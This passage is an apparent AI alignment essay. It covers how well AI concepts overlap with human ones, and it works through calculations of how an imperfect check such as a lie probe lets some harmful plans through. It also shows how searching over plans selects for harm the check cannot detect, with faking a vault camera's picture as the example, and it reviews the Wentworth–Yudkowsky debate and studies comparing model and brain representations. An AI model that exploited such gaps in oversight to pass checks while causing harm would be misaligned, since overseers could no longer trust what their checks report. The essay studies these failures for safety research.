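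In simulations, Wynn and colleagues started with similarities computed from the true scores and gradually corrupted them. As the overlap fell, the agents took more immoral actions. Below a certain level of overlap, they did worse than a baseline agent that ignored similarities. The researchers then compared similarities from 20 language models with human judgements about 50 short descriptions of actions. Agents with more human-like similarities did better, including on 25 actions they had never tried.

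Errors in $K_*$ did more damage than errors in $K$. So it matters most that a model shares the human sense of how unfamiliar cases relate to familiar ones, and a measure averaged over familiar cases can miss this. The test was also easy, because the agent chose from ten randomly drawn actions at each step, and nothing searched for actions that its similarities would lead it to misjudge.

### Harm that gets past a check

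For the second calculation, suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans for the vault and 10 of them are harmful. Overseers can describe 8 of the 10 in concepts they share with the AI, such as "bribes the guard". The other 2 depend on something like the unknown transistor effect. Suppose also that a check catches none of the harmful plans that overseers can't describe and 90 percent of those they can, which is close to the recall of the better lie probes.

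The check misses an average of 0.8 of the 8 plans and both of the other 2, so an average of 2.8 harmful plans remain. If the model were fully alien, all 10 would remain. But 2 of the 2.8 remaining plans, or 71 percent, are in the part that the overseers can't describe, compared with 20 percent before the check.

| Harmful plans the overseers can describe | Share of those caught | Harmful plans left |
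|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | – | 10 |
| 8 of 10 | 90% | 2.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 100% | 2 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 1.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 90% | 1 |

When people can describe 8 plans, making the check perfect helps slightly less than learning to describe one more. This is a reason to teach people new concepts even when each takes weeks, provided they can tell which concepts matter. The calculation slightly underestimates oversight in the alien case, because a check might catch some plans that no one understands by detecting a side effect, such as an unusual amount of memory access.

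### What a search does to the remainder

So far the plans have been a fixed list. A planner that searches for good plans will also change how common each kind of plan is. If it favours only plans that pass the check, and harmful plans have no other advantage, the harmful plans that the check can detect will disappear, and the harmful share will fall from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

The problem arises when causing harm also raises a plan's score. In the SmartVault, faking the camera's picture may be easier than stopping the thief. Suppose the planner works in rounds. In each round it discards the plans that fail the check and makes variants of the rest, twice as many for a harmful plan as for a harmless one. Each variant of a harmful plan is harmful in the same way as its parent, but gets a fresh check.

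Harmful plans that the overseers can describe then double each round, but only a tenth get through, so their number falls to a fifth of what it was. The others double. The table gives the share of surviving plans that are harmful, starting from 1 percent.

| Share of harmful plans the overseers can describe | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 91% | 99.7% |
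| 80% | 6% | 67% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 9% | 77% |
| All | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

An overlap of 80 percent is much better than none when there is little search, but with a lot of search the result is nearly the same as with an alien ontology. Going from no overlap to 99 percent cuts the number of harmful plans the check can't detect to a hundredth, but a population that doubles each round makes up that difference in fewer than seven rounds. The exact figures depend on the invented two-to-one advantage. A smaller advantage would delay the result, but any advantage would eventually produce it.

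Developers who train a model against a probe, or who keep revising a system until it passes an audit, also select for whatever the probe or audit can't detect, even if they don't intend to. They can limit the damage by searching less, for instance by comparing a few plans instead of millions, though they will miss some good ones.

Image classifiers' concepts can match people's on ordinary images but differ on images found by deliberate search. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post, describes classifiers that label ordinary photographs of apples as people do. A search over tiny pixel changes can find a picture that still looks like an apple to a person but that the classifier confidently labels a toaster. Searching for the image that the classifier scores as most apple-like also produces something that people wouldn't choose.

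The same post reports a partial remedy from Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to label an image consistently at several resolutions. These classifiers were harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, a search for changes that would get an elephant labelled as a dinosaur coloured it green and added spikes. The classifier's concept of an elephant had evidently moved closer to the human one, although the old and new classifiers might have scored about equally well on ordinary photographs.

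The post applies this to goodness. Some people see the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, as evidence that training can find a general concept of good. The post accepts that Opus 3 may be genuinely good, but suggests that its concept could agree with ours in a very large number of directions and still diverge from it under strong optimisation. The post leaves this open, but if it is true, handing important decisions to such a model would be riskier than its everyday behaviour suggests.

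The average degree of overlap is a poor guide to safety because it doesn't show which concepts are missing. For example, two models might each share 80 percent of human concepts. If the first lacks only concepts from geology, its overseers may never notice. But if the second lacks the concepts that distinguish a real diamond from a convincing picture of one, a search for highly rated plans will find some that exploit the gap. Overlap is also usually measured on ordinary examples, and such a search leads away from those.

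### Where the overlap would fall

Wentworth and Yudkowsky both think an alien ontology would be disastrous, but they disagree about how likely one is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI risk to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis failed badly, he would consider a 99 percent chance of doom reasonable.

Wentworth argues that developers couldn't give such an AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions faithfully, because nothing in its ontology would correspond to the words. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would be using its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that concept and took fewer resources to keep. Researchers using interpretability would find weak correlations that failed in new situations. Wentworth says that assuming no translation exists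 is an oversimplification. He thinks the more realistic danger is a translation so long that developers would need very high precision to instil it, as with the 10,000-bit definition above.

Wentworth thinks most human concepts probably have a faithful translation of manageable length. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20 percent.

Wentworth based his account of Yudkowsky's position on an earlier statement that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky's reply to the post describes something closer to partial overlap. He expects the most agreement in concepts for predicting the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less agreement in concepts tied to action, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the thinker as well as the world.

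Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI that has nothing like effort may have no use for the category. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky counts both corrigibility and human values as heavily reflective. One participant in the discussion pointed out that much of what people value concerns their own experiences, such as pain and delight, or control over their own future. By contrast, a robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe has a goal with almost no reflective content.

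If Yudkowsky is right about which concepts AI models are more likely to share with humans, the overlap is smallest among the concepts most needed to specify a goal in human terms. A model could then share nearly all the concepts in a physics textbook and still be as dangerous as one with alien concepts when it searches for ways to satisfy "what people value".

The best reply is that an AI has to predict both people and electrons. Human behaviour depends on human values, so an efficient model of anything that people strongly affect should contain those values as fairly explicit variables. This may even apply to values that people haven't worked out yet. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, a clear idea of what people care about would help an AI predict their clumsy attempts to express it.

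Another participant objected that people's choices often contradict the values they profess. The reply was that a good predictor would represent the professed values too, because people use them to understand themselves and act partly on that understanding. So it is plausible that a capable model represents human values in some form, even if it has to learn them as facts about another species. The person who made this argument saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble ours, and claimed only that research would be easier if human values were represented somewhere.

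An AI could also make predictions without using any human concepts. An extreme example in the discussion is an AI that simulates the world as quantum fields. Its simulation contains people, and it can predict what they will say, but it never reasons in terms of people. Anyone giving it an instruction would need to specify that instruction in terms of quantum fields.

Critics objected that an AI trained on vast amounts of English would need a reliable way to translate its fields into English words, and that it could predict how a person would answer "Does this count as the company?" Defenders of the example replied that this works only while there is a person whose answer the AI can predict. During training, "what the philosopher thinks" might have matched sound waves in a particular room or the contents of one computer's memory. Once the philosopher leaves the room, those signals no longer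 reflect anyone's opinion, but the AI may keep optimising for them.

No real AI could simulate the world this way, so the example shows only that good prediction doesn't logically require human concepts. A limited model has to compress what it knows, and "person" is a very good compression. One commenter argued that an AI with no access to human concepts couldn't use our science either, because it wouldn't understand our books and would have to rediscover everything by slow experiment. An AI that could read the science could probably also learn our values. This makes it less likely that a completely alien AI would be immediately dangerous, but it is a weaker argument against Yudkowsky's ordering, in which the AI learns our science but not our values.

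Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any concept its developers choose, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He hopes that other techniques, such as retargeting the search, will. Anthropic has had difficulty getting alignment training to generalise, which is evidence for their shared concern.

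### Overlap in more capable models

Wentworth's sketch of the alien case assumes that AI ontologies grow stranger as AI becomes more powerful. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* reproduces a curve by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which interpretability falls, rises, then falls again as models get stronger. On this curve, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Concepts become clearer and more familiar as models approach human ability, then become alien as models surpass it.

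The essay predicts that the last part of the curve will apply only to some concepts. Since the ancient Greeks, people have replaced their basic concepts of physics several times, but not their concept of a dog. According to the essay, there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use, so a model that has learned the human concept would probably keep it. The essay describes alien concepts as very likely in mathematics and fundamental physics. It also predicts them in specialised activities, where a concept is useful only for a particular purpose, just as people think of a piece of wood as a pawn only because of chess.

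This ordering conflicts with Yudkowsky's, which puts the most overlap in the sciences. Both could be partly right. A model might use a recognisable concept of an electron to read textbooks but make its best predictions with something else. A probe for "electron" would then find that concept without showing overseers how the model made those predictions.

The clearest measured rise and fall in similarity as models improve comes from vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared image classifiers with recordings from a region of monkeys' brains that helps to recognise objects. As classifiers improved on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a photograph, their activations also predicted the neurons' responses better, up to an accuracy of about 70 percent. At that accuracy, the best-fitting classifiers explained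 about half of the variation in the responses. Among more accurate classifiers, the fit got worse.

Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared classifiers with people, who had marked the parts of each picture they considered important for recognising the object. The most accurate classifiers relied more on other things, such as background textures or even labels in the image. This is some evidence against the essay's optimism about perceptual concepts. The classifiers still call a dog a dog, but they go by different features, and a search can exploit that kind of difference. The decline isn't inevitable, because when the researchers trained classifiers to use the regions people had marked, the classifiers' mistakes became more human-like and their fit to the neurons improved.

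Language models' similarity to the brain has mostly levelled off. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed eight models of up to 6.9 billion parameters through training. The models' similarity to the brain's language network peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, then stayed level or declined, while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) likewise reports that models with about 3 billion parameters match brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly handles grammar and other formal rules. The plateau may therefore mean only that the models had learned grammar, and it is weak evidence about whether they share human concepts such as theft.

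Two studies from 2026 test concepts closer to the ones in dispute. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compared how 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning. More capable models agreed better with people on every aspect except emotion and animacy (how much a word suggests something living). The researchers also used the ratings to explain how the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of a storyteller. In that analysis, human and model ratings differed most in emotion, animacy and social meaning.

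*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It asked each model to list what came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", then sorted the answers into four categories, among them emotions and inner states. It then measured how well the models' use of each category across the nouns correlated with people's. The best average correlation was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states.

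When the researchers instead asked for ratings, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did do better. So the models have much of this information but don't use it the way people do, which resembles the difference between the recovery and use tests. A less interesting possibility is that a model asked to list properties of "justice" writes like a reference book, whatever its concept of justice is.

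These results loosely fit Yudkowsky's ordering, since emotion and inner experience lag behind, but they don't establish it. Steering with emotion vectors changed Claude's behaviour largely as the labels would suggest, so a model can extensively use a concept that it seldom mentions. It is also unclear whether training models on more than text would close the gap. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that current methods of training on several kinds of data may limit similarity to human concepts instead of improving it.

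Better-performing language models seem to arrange concepts in more similar ways, according to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). But Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of overlap with humans. An overseer who uses one model to check another may find that both lack the same concept.

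None of these studies measured how the boundary of a concept such as "tampering" or "consent" changes as models improve. Researchers could measure this by searching for scenes where a model applies the concept differently from people who know what happened, and recording how much search it takes to find one. If each new model required more search than the last, the overlap between the models' concept and people's would be growing in the sense that matters for a planner.
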